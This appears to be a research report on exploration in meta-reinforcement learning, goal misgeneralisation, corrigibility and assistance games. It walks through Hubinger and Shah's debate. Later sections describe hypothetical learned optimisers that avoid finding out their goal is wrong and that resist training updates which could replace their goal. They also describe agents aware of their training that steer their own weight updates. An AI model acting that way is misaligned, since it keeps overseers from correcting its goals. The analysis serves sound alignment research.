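In the standard bandit, Thompson sampling, a well-known exploration rule, scored 0.614 and an ε-greedy rule scored 0.499. The effect of block length agrees with the two-armed example above, where trying the unknown arm loses 0.2 in reward and then gains 0.16 on each later pull. Trying it is therefore worthwhile if the discounted number of later pulls is above 1.25. With a discount of 0.9, that number is 6.7 at a mean block length of 30, 1.5 at a length of 3, and 0 at a length of 1.

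However, the zero scores show only that the agent's performance depended on information from earlier episodes, not whether it explored to find that information. If the task changes after every episode, nothing the agent learns about one bandit helps with the next, so no strategy can beat random choice on average. An agent that can't remember past results can't exploit them, so it has no reason to gather them. More memory didn't always help, since the bandit agent scored higher with 256 tokens than with 1,024.

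Rentschler and Roberts set the episode discount to zero, so that training credited an action only with reward from the current episode. In the two-armed example, such an agent should compare 0.6 with 0.4 and take the safe arm every time. But Rentschler and Roberts were surprised to find that the bandit agents still showed what they regard as exploratory behaviour, with no appreciable loss of performance. In the gridworld, performance fell from 0.670 to 0.408.

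Rentschler and Roberts explain this by an effect they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling draws a possible value for each arm from the agent's beliefs, pulls the arm with the highest draw and then updates the beliefs. In the two-armed example, the draw for the unknown arm is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so the agent tries that arm 40% of the time. A value network should output the average reward rather than a random draw. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that a transformer's output instead varies with small details of its long context, much like a draw from the distribution of rewards. Choosing the highest output would then approximate Thompson sampling, even though the calculation includes no lasting benefit from exploring. They think the effect is weaker in the gridworld because the network has to estimate rewards many steps ahead, and they acknowledge that the mechanism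 has no theoretical proof.

This would differ from Bayes-optimal exploration in how it responds to the number of pulls left. A Bayes-optimal agent stops trying unknown arms near the end of a trial, when too few pulls remain to use the result, whereas a Thompson sampler ignores how many remain. On a single last pull in the two-armed example, the sampler's average reward is 0.52, less than the 0.6 from the safe arm. Varying the number of remaining pulls would help to show which kind of exploration an agent has learned. It would also test whether the behaviour fits Rentschler and Roberts's own definition of exploration, as choosing actions "with the aim of acquiring information".

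Their main evidence for the sampling account is that the agent's choices varied widely at the start of a block and became more consistent with experience. They measured this by running the same bandit several times, each time with different random episodes already in the agent's memory. But a purely greedy agent could produce the same pattern. If the remembered episodes came from the same bandit, each run would start with a different small sample of results and therefore a different favourite arm. The favourites would converge as the samples grew.

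These random episodes also matter for the main result. In all the tests, Rentschler and Roberts filled the agent's memory with random experience before its first action, and their description does not make clear whether that experience came from the task being tested. If it did, the agent already had some of the information it was supposed to seek and could score well by exploiting it. If it came from other tasks, it did not help directly but may have supplied the variation that looks like sampling.

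The gridworld agent's movements are better evidence of search. Over ten trials on one grid, it spent none of its time at the goal during the first three episodes and 2.1% from the eighth episode on, while its visits spread outwards from its starting position, so it must have learned something during the test. In some trials, though, the agent never reached the goal, and in others it found the goal early by luck and stopped looking.

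Training also relied on recorded streams in which a program chose every action at random, so the agent's own reluctance to explore could never reduce the supply of useful data. Q-learning also helps because it values an action as if the best-looking choices will follow, even if the recorded choices were poor. In the two-armed bandit, it can work out that trying the unknown arm is worth 1.92 even when the data contain no good use of the result. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a value network can learn exploratory behaviour without a bonus when something else supplies varied data, but it does not show that an agent learning from its own choices would learn to do so.

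### When early training punishes exploration

*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) gives a reason why training may not teach an agent to explore. Early in training, the agent is bad at using information, so exploring lowers its total reward. Training then makes it explore less, so it doesn't get the practice it needs to use information well.

The three-pull bandit shows how strict the requirement is. Suppose that after trying the unknown arm, the agent takes the better arm on each later pull with probability q and the worse one otherwise. A correct choice earns 0.76 on average. A mistake earns only 0.24, because the agent then takes the safe arm when the other pays 1 and takes the other when it pays 0. Exploring earns

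0.4 + 2·(0.76q + 0.24(1 − q)) = 0.88 + 1.04q

This beats the safe return of 1.8 only if q exceeds about 0.885. An agent that chooses at random after exploring has a q of 0.5 and earns 1.40. More pulls lower the threshold, but only to 0.735 for ten pulls and never below 0.69. The threshold is also lower when mistakes are less harmful. For example, it is 0.625 if the agent chooses the safe arm whenever it fails to use the result.

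If the agent explores with probability p, its expected total is

J = 1.8 + p·(1.04q − 0.92)

Gradient ascent changes p in proportion to 1.04q − 0.92, which is negative at first, and changes q in proportion to 1.04p. The less the agent explores, the more slowly it learns to use what it finds, and at p = 0 it stops learning this at all. Training teaches the agent to explore only if q passes 0.885, the point where p starts to rise, before p reaches zero. If training adjusts both numbers directly and at the same speed, starting from a q of 0.5, this happens when p starts above about 0.38. If q changes only a quarter as fast as p, p has to start above 0.77. Slow progress on q seems more realistic, because using information requires memory and a different response to each result, while pulling the safe arm requires neither.

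Norman and Clune tested RL² on a bandit of this sort with ten arms and 100 pulls. One arm always gave a reward of 0.5. The others had average rewards drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0, with noise added on each pull. In four of the five training runs, the final agent pulled only the fixed arm and scored 50. The fifth did somewhat better, which brought the average to 56.1. Thompson sampling scored 123.3.

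With the fixed arm's reward lowered to 0, RL² earned a total of 117.9. Every reward was the same or lower, yet the agent's total more than doubled, because exploring early no longer meant giving up a good arm. This is strong evidence for this explanation, since the method and the number of arms stayed the same and an agent that exploits well can find the best arm in both versions.

They found similar failures in two larger tasks. In Dark Treasure Rooms, an agent that cannot see moves through a 9×9 grid containing eight objects, over ten episodes of nine steps. Each object gives a reward between −4 and 2, so the first visit to an object loses 1 on average. A third of the objects are worth revisiting and give an average reward of 1, so finding a new object adds an expected third of a point to each later episode. Exploring therefore increases total reward only if the agent reliably revisits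 the good objects for more than three later episodes. RL² learned to stay almost still. In Ray Maze, where each goal gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise, it learned to spin on the spot.

Norman and Clune say that such agents fail however long they train. Their learning curves for the treasure rooms support this, with RL² settling near zero almost immediately. The evidence is weaker for the bandit, where the RL² runs were still improving after ten hours and one of the five partly escaped. An agent that keeps some randomness in its actions could in principle escape later, and an entropy bonus might give it longer to do so.

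Training a single policy end to end sometimes produces elaborate exploration. Beck and colleagues cite DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a 2023 system that learned to explore in a large family of simulated tasks. They add that this may require tasks that gradually get harder, help from previously trained networks and a lot of data. Norman and Clune note that the agent always maximised the return of its current episode, so its tasks may not have required it to give up reward early on.

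### Training the two skills separately

The simplest remedy is to set the reward for the first episodes to zero during training, as E-RL², a variant of RL², does. In the three-pull bandit, the agent then loses no reward by exploring on the first pull. But with the harsher kind of mistake, exploring still increases expected reward only when q exceeds 0.69, because an agent that misuses the result loses reward on the pulls that count. Training also has to credit a later success to the unrewarded episodes that led to it, and the designers must choose the number of these episodes in advance.

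First-Explore, Norman and Clune's own method, trains two policies. The explore policy gathers information over several episodes. After each one, the exploit policy plays its own episode with access to everything the explore policy has seen. Training makes the exploit policy imitate its own episodes that match or beat the best return so far. It makes the explore policy imitate its own episodes after which the exploit policy set a new best. The explore policy is therefore not penalised for the reward it gives up. In the bandit, the exploit policy gets practice at using information however much reward exploring gives up, so q can rise even if p has not.

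The method accounts for the reward lost to exploring only after training. It tries different numbers of exploring episodes, exploits for the rest, and keeps the number with the highest total reward. With two perfectly trained policies and three pulls, it would choose one exploring pull, for a total of 1.92, over none, for a total of 1.8.

The table gives the average totals. VariBAD is a meta-RL method that trains part of its network to predict rewards and next states, which gives the policy an explicit estimate of the task it is in.

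| Task | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, fixed arm pays 0.5 | 127.7 | 56.1 | not included | not included |
| Bandit, fixed arm pays 0 | 128.4 | 117.9 | not included | not included |
| Treasure rooms, objects pay −4 to 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Treasure rooms, objects pay 0 to 2 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Ray Maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

In Ray Maze, First-Explore's total of 0.47 is about three-quarters of the best possible total. A first visit to a goal loses 0.4 on average, and each of the three remaining episodes then gains an average of 0.3 if the agent returns only to goals that gave a positive reward. Exploring in the first episode therefore adds 0.5 to the total. If the first goal was bad, which happens 70% of the time, trying another in the second episode adds 0.2. A third attempt would lower the total by 0.1, so the best possible total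 is 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.64.

The split into two policies may not explain all of First-Explore's lead. It also used its own update method and a transformer, and it beat the other methods even in the versions where exploring didn't mean giving up reward. Norman and Clune left VariBAD and HyperX out of the bandit comparison because neither did well even with the fixed arm at 0, so the bandit results don't show whether those methods avoid the trap.

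First-Explore rewards each exploring episode only for how well the exploit episode that follows does, so the agent doesn't learn to plan a series of explorations. Norman and Clune give the example of searching a plain over four days from a camp in the middle. Walking in a spiral covers as much new ground on the first day as searching one quarter of the plain, but the searcher then has to cross old ground on the other three days. A more serious problem is that training doesn't discourage harmful exploration, because negative rewards during exploring episodes aren't counted. A robot chef trained this way might make dangerous mistakes in a real kitchen while exploring. Norman and Clune suggest adding a safety penalty, which would restore some of the disincentive to explore that their method removes.

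DREAM, a method from 2021, starts from a related problem. An agent can't learn to exploit information it has never gathered, and it gets no reward for gathering information it can't exploit. As Beck and colleagues describe it, DREAM breaks this circle by telling the exploit policy which task it is in. During training a network compresses the task's identity into a short code that keeps only what the exploit policy needs. A separate explore policy then earns a reward at each step for improving a prediction of that code:

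r_t = ‖z − ẑ_{t−1}‖² − ‖z − ẑ_t‖² − c

Here z is the true code, ẑ_t is the prediction after step t, and c is a small penalty for each step. In the bandit, let the code be 1 if the unknown arm is good and 0 if it is bad. The best initial prediction is 0.4. Pulling the unknown arm removes an error of 0.36 if the arm is good and 0.16 if it is bad, for an average reward of 0.24 − c. Pulling the safe arm reveals nothing and gives a reward of −c. The explore policy therefore learns to try the unknown arm whatever the value of q, and the exploit policy learns how to act on the arm's quality before the explore policy has to discover it.

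DREAM depends on its designers being able to label every training task. Norman and Clune object that it can't handle new tasks that appear during training, which would prevent it from building up skill over a sequence of increasingly hard problems. Beck and colleagues add that it may do poorly when it has too few free episodes to explore properly, or none at all.

HyperX keeps a single policy and adds bonuses to its reward. One resembles RND, which rewards unfamiliar scenes, but it rewards unfamiliar combinations of a state and a belief. An agent can therefore earn it by returning to a familiar place with new knowledge. Another bonus rewards the agent for reaching situations where its predictions about the task are still poor. Both fade to zero during training, so that by the end the policy is optimised only for the original reward.

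Beck and colleagues call this meta-exploration, because it gathers data about ways of exploring. In this report's terms, it is across-episode exploration used to teach within-episode exploration. Hubinger said that within-episode exploration ordinarily comes naturally. But training can reinforce it only after the agent has, in some runs, both made a useful discovery and responded to it competently. In the three-pull bandit, with q at 0.5, a bonus of more than 0.40 per trial would make exploring worthwhile and give the agent time to practise. The agent would keep exploring after the bonus faded only if q had passed 0.885 by then.

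In the version of the treasure rooms where exploring loses reward, HyperX's agents did not reach that point. They moved about more than the RL² agents, but mostly through squares they had already visited, and they failed to exploit what they found. Their total reward rose slowly towards zero during training, which Norman and Clune attribute to the agents learning to stay still as the bonus shrank. Training for ten times as long produced the same curve, stretched over the longer run.

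## What does an agent explore for when its goal differs from the training goal?

In the bandits and treasure rooms, exploring was worthwhile when the information raised the agent's reward. A mesa-optimiser should instead value information by how much it advances its mesa-objective. Hubinger argued that such an agent will therefore look for anything that helps it reach its goal, but not for evidence that the goal is wrong.

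Hubinger observed that exploration is usually instrumental, meaning that an agent explores for the sake of some other goal. He distinguished "capability exploration", which helps an agent pursue its present goal, from "objective exploration", which yields evidence about which goal it should have. He concluded that instrumental exploration provides capability exploration but not objective exploration.

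### The green arrow and the end of the maze

Hubinger's example comes from an experiment he had proposed earlier. An agent trains on small mazes with a green arrow at the end, then enters a larger maze where the arrow is somewhere else. It might get lost, reach the end as intended, or navigate skilfully to the arrow. Hubinger found the last outcome the most worrying, because the agent would be competently pursuing a goal its designers did not intend.

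Suppose the test maze has two rooms, with the arrow in one and the end of the maze in the other, and the agent may enter only one. It scores 1 for reaching its goal. An arrow-seeker that doesn't know which room is which has to guess, so it scores 0.5 on average. If it can get a map for a 0.1 deduction, it does, because the map raises its expected score to 0.9 after the deduction.

Now suppose the agent knows where both things are and can ask which of them training rewards, for a penalty of 0.1. The arrow-seeker may be unsure what training rewards, but it will go to the arrow whatever the answer is, so asking lowers its score from 1 to 0.9. Even without the penalty, the answer would be useless to it unless it could use the answer to protect its goal from later training.

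The result changes if the agent's goal is to reach whichever of the two its designers want, and it thinks both are equally likely. It then scores 0.5 by guessing and 0.9 by asking. The table also shows the scores on the base objective, which here is to reach the end of the maze.

| Agent and what it can find out | Score by its own goal, without and with the information | Score by the base objective, without and with the information |
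|---|---|---|
| Arrow-seeker, which room is which | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.5 → −0.1 |
| Arrow-seeker, which goal training rewards | 1 → 0.9 | 0 → −0.1 |
| Evenly unsure agent, which goal training rewards | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.5 → 0.9 |

An arrow-seeker with a map does worse on the base objective than one that guesses, because the guesser walks into the right room by mistake half the time and the one with a map never does. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar point about policies that plan with learned models of the world and the reward. If the reward model is biased, a better world model can make matters worse, because the policy then plans more competently for the wrong goal.

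Training on the return doesn't correct this, because the arrow and the end are in the same room in every training maze. Reading the map raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9 by either objective, so training reinforces it. Asking which goal training rewards lowers the score from 1 to 0.9, again by either objective, because both answers lead to the same room. Even an agent that began training evenly unsure between the two goals would therefore learn not to ask, and the mazes themselves wouldn't teach it which goal is right.

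Ray had predicted that episode boundaries would disappear, but Hubinger thought this problem would remain even if they did. An agent that explores continuously to further its current goal still has no reason to help anyone find out what that goal is or how to change it.

### Uncertainty about the goal

Shah replied that an agent should explore its objective as it explores anything else, according to the value of information. It only has to be uncertain about the objective. If the agent gives the less likely goal probability p and asking a question lowers its score by c, its expected score is 1 − p if it acts at once and 1 − c if it asks. It should therefore ask whenever p is greater than c. If c is 0.1, it should keep asking until it is at least 90% sure of one goal.

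Shah compared this with assistance games, a family of models in which a machine helps a person whose objective it doesn't know at the start. In the version in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a parameter θ encodes the human's objective. The human knows θ, while the robot has only a prior, a probability for each possible value of θ. The robot watches what the human does, updates its belief and then acts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to conversations, where an assistant has to decide whether to ask what a user meant. The user and the assistant share one reward:

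R = G(s, θ) − C(a_user, a_agent)

G is the value of the situation s given the user's real goal, and C is the penalty for what the two of them do. In the maze, θ is either "arrow" or "end", G is 1 for entering the right room, and C is 0.1 for asking a question.

The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates the idea with a sealed envelope. Someone writes down a utility function, which scores how good each outcome is, and seals it in the envelope. The AI has to maximise this function without seeing it, so a person's correction is evidence about what the function is. An AI with a fixed goal of making paperclips would instead resist reprogramming, because reprogramming would lead to fewer paperclips.

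Hubinger agreed with Shah about the value of information but didn't think it settled the matter. He wasn't sure what an agent that values information in this way would look like, how to produce such an agent, or how to verify that an agent was of this kind. Even if those problems were solved, he was unsure what probabilities the agent should assign to the possible objectives and how it should learn them.

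The maze shows why each of these is hard. Ordinary training won't produce the unsure agent, since asking never improves its score in the training mazes. The designers could add a bonus for asking, but then an arrow-seeker could learn to ask for the sake of the bonus, so seeing an agent ask would not verify that it cares about the answer. The probabilities matter too. If the agent considers only the arrow and the end as possible goals, and its designers want it to find a blue door, asking which of the two they prefer will not lead it there. Shah himself had said that without a well-specified distribution over objectives there is no proper way to explore them, just as there is no proper way to explore an environment without some prior about what one might see.

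Recent work on assistance games mostly assumes that the difficulties Hubinger raises have already been resolved. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* follows the usual convention that both players know the prior. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* gives the agent a fixed model of user behaviour, which it needs to interpret what the user says. An error in that model can make asking harmful. Suppose the unsure agent expects 0.9 from asking because it believes that people always answer correctly. If they are right only 80% of the time, it gets 0.7, which is still better than guessing. If they are right 55% of the time, it gets 0.45 and would have done better to guess.

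Philosophers and economists have also studied this problem, which they treat as uncertainty about one's own values. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) describes work from the 1970s in which an agent treats its values as an unknown number and updates its beliefs about that number by Bayes' rule, which is close to what Shah proposed. It also describes a rival model by Isaac Levi, in which some values have no single correct rate of exchange, so an agent's choices need not fit any utility function. Such an agent could not simply assign a probability to each possible objective and average over them. According to the paper, uncertainty about values is underdeveloped as a formal topic compared with uncertainty about facts, which supports Hubinger's view that the choice of distribution is a real problem.

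Shah also pointed out that an agent doesn't need to explore if someone can give it the information in another way. The unsure agent would then not need to ask. This would not help with the arrow-seeker, which has no use for the information.

### Three kinds of corrigibility

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it, including by changing its goal. Hubinger used objective exploration to divide corrigibility into three types.

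An agent has indifference corrigibility if it doesn't mind whether people modify its goal. An indifferent arrow-seeker would let its designers retrain it to seek the end of the maze, but it wouldn't accept a penalty of 0.1 to tell them that it needed retraining. Exploration corrigibility adds objective exploration, so the agent looks for information that helps people correct its goal. It might visit both the arrow and the end to see which one earns the reward. With cooperation corrigibility, the agent's own objective is also to do what people want, and it acts under uncertainty about which goal they want it to have, as the agent in an assistance game does.

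Hubinger said he was classifying types of corrigibility, not recommending assistance games. He thought it quite plausible that an agent could be safe enough without cooperation corrigibility. His other two types depend on making an agent indifferent to changes in its goal, and he left open how to do that.

### What agents do when two goals come apart

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The researchers modified several simple video games so that two goals coincided, or nearly did, in training but differed in testing.

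| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin is in a random place | Ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the upper right corner | The cheese is in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | The goal is a yellow line | The maze contains a yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
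| Keys and Chests | There are twice as many chests as keys, and opening a chest earns a reward | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The cheese maze put Hubinger's proposal into practice with the roles swapped. Hubinger had imagined an agent that learned to seek an object when its designers wanted it to reach a place, but the maze agent learned to seek a place instead of the cheese. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that this sort of failure can happen even when the designers specify the reward correctly.

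The agents in these games had little chance to explore their objectives. They were feedforward networks, which carry nothing from one step to the next except what the screen shows, so they couldn't try one goal, notice that it earned nothing and try the other. In CoinRun, reaching the coin also ends the episode. The experiments confirm that an agent can keep its skills while pursuing the wrong goal, but they don't test Hubinger's claim that a capable agent with the wrong goal would not examine that goal.

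*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) shows how an agent's training history shapes its goal. Brown and Young trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, then trained most of them on a second object. They tested each agent on all 276 pairings of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pairing. For each agent, they gave every object a single score and used the scores to predict which object in a new pair the agent would reach more often. The predictions were right 90% of the time, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences even between objects they had never trained on.

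Goals from the first stage of training often survived the second. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which each feature has a value and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its features' values until the object's total reaches a fixed level. In the simplest version of the model, with every feature equally easy to learn, the change to each of the object's two features is

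Δw = (L − v) / 2

where L is the fixed level and v is the object's value before training. Take L = 1 and start from zero. After training on a red cross, red and cross are each worth 0.5. A black cross then starts at 0.5, so training on it adds 0.25 to each of its features. Black is now worth 0.25, cross 0.75 and red still 0.5. An agent that most recently earned its reward from black crosses, worth 1, would prefer a red cross, worth 1.25. The second stage of training never touched the value of red, because the agent could earn full reward without changing it.

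The model fits the data well, although a version that ignores the order of training does nearly as well. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and a single run for each agent. They found that shape usually mattered more than colour, but Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred colour. It therefore remains hard to predict which wrong goal an agent will learn. The tests recorded only which object the agent reached first, so they cannot show whether any agent would have tried both.

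### Looking for rival goals from outside the agent

If the agent won't look for situations that would expose its goal, the training process can. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a training level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly by the right one. Suppose the arrow and the end are in different rooms in 1% of Hubinger's training mazes. An arrow-seeker that navigates perfectly scores 0.99 on average, so a training run that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may produce that agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the margin by which training falls short of the best possible score.

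Their remedy changes the training objective to minimising the agent's worst-case regret. A second process, the adversary, chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Against an arrow-seeker, the adversary would choose only mazes with the arrow and the end in different rooms, which raises the average regret from 0.01 to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within a small margin of the optimum on this objective is also within that margin on any mixture of the available levels, so it can't lose much reward on them by pursuing the wrong goal.

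In practice, the adversary has to find the distinguishing levels. The researchers tested the idea in three grid games, two of them based on Langosco and colleagues' cheese maze and Keys and Chests, with distinguishing levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of the total. In those two games, agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the cheese game, agents trained with any version of the adversary learned the right goal at 1%. Training with the strongest version, which could edit levels and had access to the best possible score on each, was robust in all three games at every share above zero.

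The adversary has an exploration problem of its own, because it normally has to estimate the best possible score from the best the agent has achieved. In Keys and Chests, the agent rarely scored highly on the distinguishing levels by chance, so the estimates were poor, and the level-editing adversary did worse than ordinary training. When there were no distinguishing levels at the start, the method worked only if its edits could create some. The method also needs the reward to be correct on those rare levels, even though the designer may not have thought about them.

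This is objective exploration of a sort, but the designed training process does it across episodes, and the agent itself doesn't explore what its goal should be. A reader of Hubinger's post made a similar point about research by Leike and colleagues, in which people judge hypothetical behaviours so that a system can learn their objectives. Hubinger had described that work as a limit on capability exploration, but the reader noted that one of its four methods for choosing behaviours explores the objective, because it picks those whose reward is most uncertain.

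### Agents that ask for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested agents that could ask an expert for help. They trained an agent on CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on 1,000 levels with the coin in a random place. When the agent asked for help, an expert trained on levels with randomly placed coins chose its next action.

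A rule outside the network, rather than the agent itself, triggered a request whenever the network's action probabilities showed too much uncertainty. This raised the number of coins collected, but the requests were poorly timed. They usually came at the far right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin, and seldom when it met the coin in the middle of the level.

Trinh and colleagues then tried a detector for unusual scenes, which used either the screen or the network's internal state as input. The internal-state version did better than the rules based on action probabilities. However, asking for help at random moments did about as well as that version and significantly better than the rules, probably because some of the random requests came before the agent had made its mistake.

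To find out how well a rule for requesting help could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the test levels, which would not be possible in real use. The controller given the screen asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller given only the agent's internal state asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state probably doesn't represent the coin at all. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues had found that their CoinRun agent's estimates of future reward were no different with a coin in view.

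This is a problem for reward uncertainty as a remedy. An agent can't be uncertain whether its goal is the coin or the right-hand end if it has no representation of the coin. Training didn't require it to form one, since running to the right always worked. Shah's calculation assumes an agent that represents both goals, but ordinary training may leave the agent without the feature it would need to ask about.

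### Is there an objective inside the network?

Hubinger thought an agent needed some internal search to have an objective that could fail in this way. Shah disagreed, because learned rules of thumb that involve no search can also carry over to new settings. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and their results are compatible with either view.

Some of their results suggest that no single objective guides everything the agent does. They trained an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. In CoinRun, the critic gave the highest value to positions next to the end wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor walked through it and kept going right in all 114 tests where it reached the wall. The actor seemed to have learned "move right" and the critic "be at the wall", and neither had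 learned "get the coin". Other researchers later examined a network from the cheese maze in about 5,000 mazes and found that it pursued several goals depending on the context, sometimes going to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

The best evidence of search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned Sokoban without a built-in planner or model of the game. They found plans inside the agent using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal state. When they altered these plans, the agent's behaviour changed. Its planning algorithm strongly resembled a parallel search forwards from the start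 and backwards from the goal.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a plan representation that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute, and that training encourages this. The network uses these steps to get a better plan, much as the maze agent uses steps to read a map. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that feeding such a network the first image of a level ten times before it moves raised its solution rate by 4.7%. The extra computation helps the network pursue its present goal, so it resembles what Hubinger calls capability exploration.

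These studies provide much stronger evidence than what Conjecture called weak in 2023, because they intervene on the plans instead of inferring them from behaviour. They tell us less about the objective. A search that works backwards needs some internal marker of where a plan should end, but that marker could respond to a target square's appearance or to its role in the game, just as the maze agent's goal could be the arrow or the end. The Sokoban researchers were looking for plans and did not try to distinguish these possibilities.

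Evidence from language models is similar but weaker. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports probes of a language model moving through a grid towards a goal. The probes recovered a rough map, the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and plans several steps long. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this information. But a probe can recover information that a network never uses, as Mikulik and colleagues' results with untrained networks suggest.

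*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such method can measure goal-directedness objectively. A behavioural test depends on what the researchers assume about goals and agents, and a probe depends on how they interpret internal states. On this view, saying that a network has a goal means only that a certain formal model fits it well. This is a stronger objection to inferring the goal behind a plan than to the Sokoban interventions, because changing a plan changes what the network does, whatever one calls the plan. The inference matters here because the goal determines whether an agent would give something up to ask about the arrow.

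## Can a learned optimiser influence exploration across episodes?

Hubinger thought that a learned optimiser could influence exploration across episodes. He argued that an agent with a fixed goal should want training to make it better at pursuing that goal without changing the goal. The agent would then have a reason to try things in one episode so that the next weight update improves it, and exploration across episodes would arise without anyone designing it. Shah disagreed, because deep reinforcement learning optimises within an episode and not across episodes. He accepted that an algorithm that planned across episodes would produce such exploration, but thought it would be a weird algorithm to use. Hubinger later accepted that such exploration normally needs an explicit incentive, but he still made an exception for agents that are aware of their own training, and called the question tricky.

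### What the agent would have to know and want

Shah had asked for a concrete example. Suppose an agent can try an unfamiliar technique that lowers its return in the current episode by 0.2, but the weight update that follows adds 0.05 to its return in each of the next ten episodes. An agent that cares only about the current episode would lose 0.2 by trying the technique, while one that cares about all eleven would gain −0.2 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.3, so it should explore.

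To reach that conclusion, the second agent has to know that it is in training, since otherwise it can't connect its current behaviour with its later skill. It also has to care about results after the episode ends and predict roughly how its behaviour will change its weights. If it values each episode at a fraction d of the one before, exploring is worthwhile only when d is above about 0.82. If it gives the predicted improvement a probability q, its expected gain is 0.5q − 0.2, so it has to be more than 40% confident. That confidence is hard to reach because the effect of an update depends on the step size and on the other episodes in the batch, which the agent normally can't see.

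The update might also change the agent's goal. Suppose each later episode is worth 1 to the agent if it keeps its goal and 0 if training replaces the goal. A 3% chance of replacement would cancel the gain from exploring. Hubinger's agent would therefore explore across episodes to become more capable, but avoid the objective exploration that could correct its goal.

A 2026 study with purpose-built language models found that a model's choice of what to try can affect what training changes.

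### Why episodic training works against it

The training algorithm credits the extra 0.05 in later episodes to the actions taken in those episodes, not to the earlier exploration. If the agent tries the technique with probability p, its expected return for the current episode changes by −0.2p, so each update pushes p down. Even if an agent reasons correctly that exploring serves its long-term goal, training would make it less likely to act on that reasoning.

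The pressure is weak if the agent rarely explores. Trying the technique once in fifty episodes lowers the average return by only 0.004, which ordinary variation in the returns could easily hide. Carlsmith uses "slack" for the room training leaves for goals that earn slightly less than the maximum reward.

Carlsmith also notes that goals don't come with time limits by default, which is a reason to expect some models to care about what happens after the incentivised episode. A model may also measure time in simulated steps or words produced, and a limit in those units need not match the calendar time that affects its weight updates. But Carlsmith points out that training penalises a long-term goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward in the current episode. For example, a model with five minutes to solve a maths problem would score badly if it spent them writing a letter urging the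 world to solve the problem within a century.

Exploring for the benefit of later episodes is the same kind of sacrifice. A long-term goal could survive training if it rarely affected behaviour, but the exploration in the example lowers the return every time. So Shah's position is the better default for ordinary episodic training, even if Hubinger is right about what the agent would want.

Engineers may also select among whole training runs, as in Carlsmith's StarCraft example. Selection on the total over the eleven episodes would then favour the exploring agent, which earns 0.3 more than one that never explores, even though its own updates discourage exploring.

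### Testing for incentives that cross episodes

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran experiments to find out when training rewards effects beyond an episode. Carlsmith cites these experiments. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a learner changing the data it will later receive. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and revealed if the learner would learn to respond to it, given enough capacity and training.

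In one reinforcement-learning test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one, but it can't observe the previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The discount factor is zero, so each step is in effect its own episode and the agent should learn to defect. As in the exploration example, the agent can take a loss now for a larger gain later, but cooperating doesn't gather any information. The test checks whether training rewards investment in later episodes, and exploration is one kind of investment.

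With policy-gradient training alone, the agents almost always learned to defect, as Shah's argument predicts. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel, regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of agents from the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the step size. The rewards stayed the same, but agents in large populations with frequent selection often learned to cooperate.

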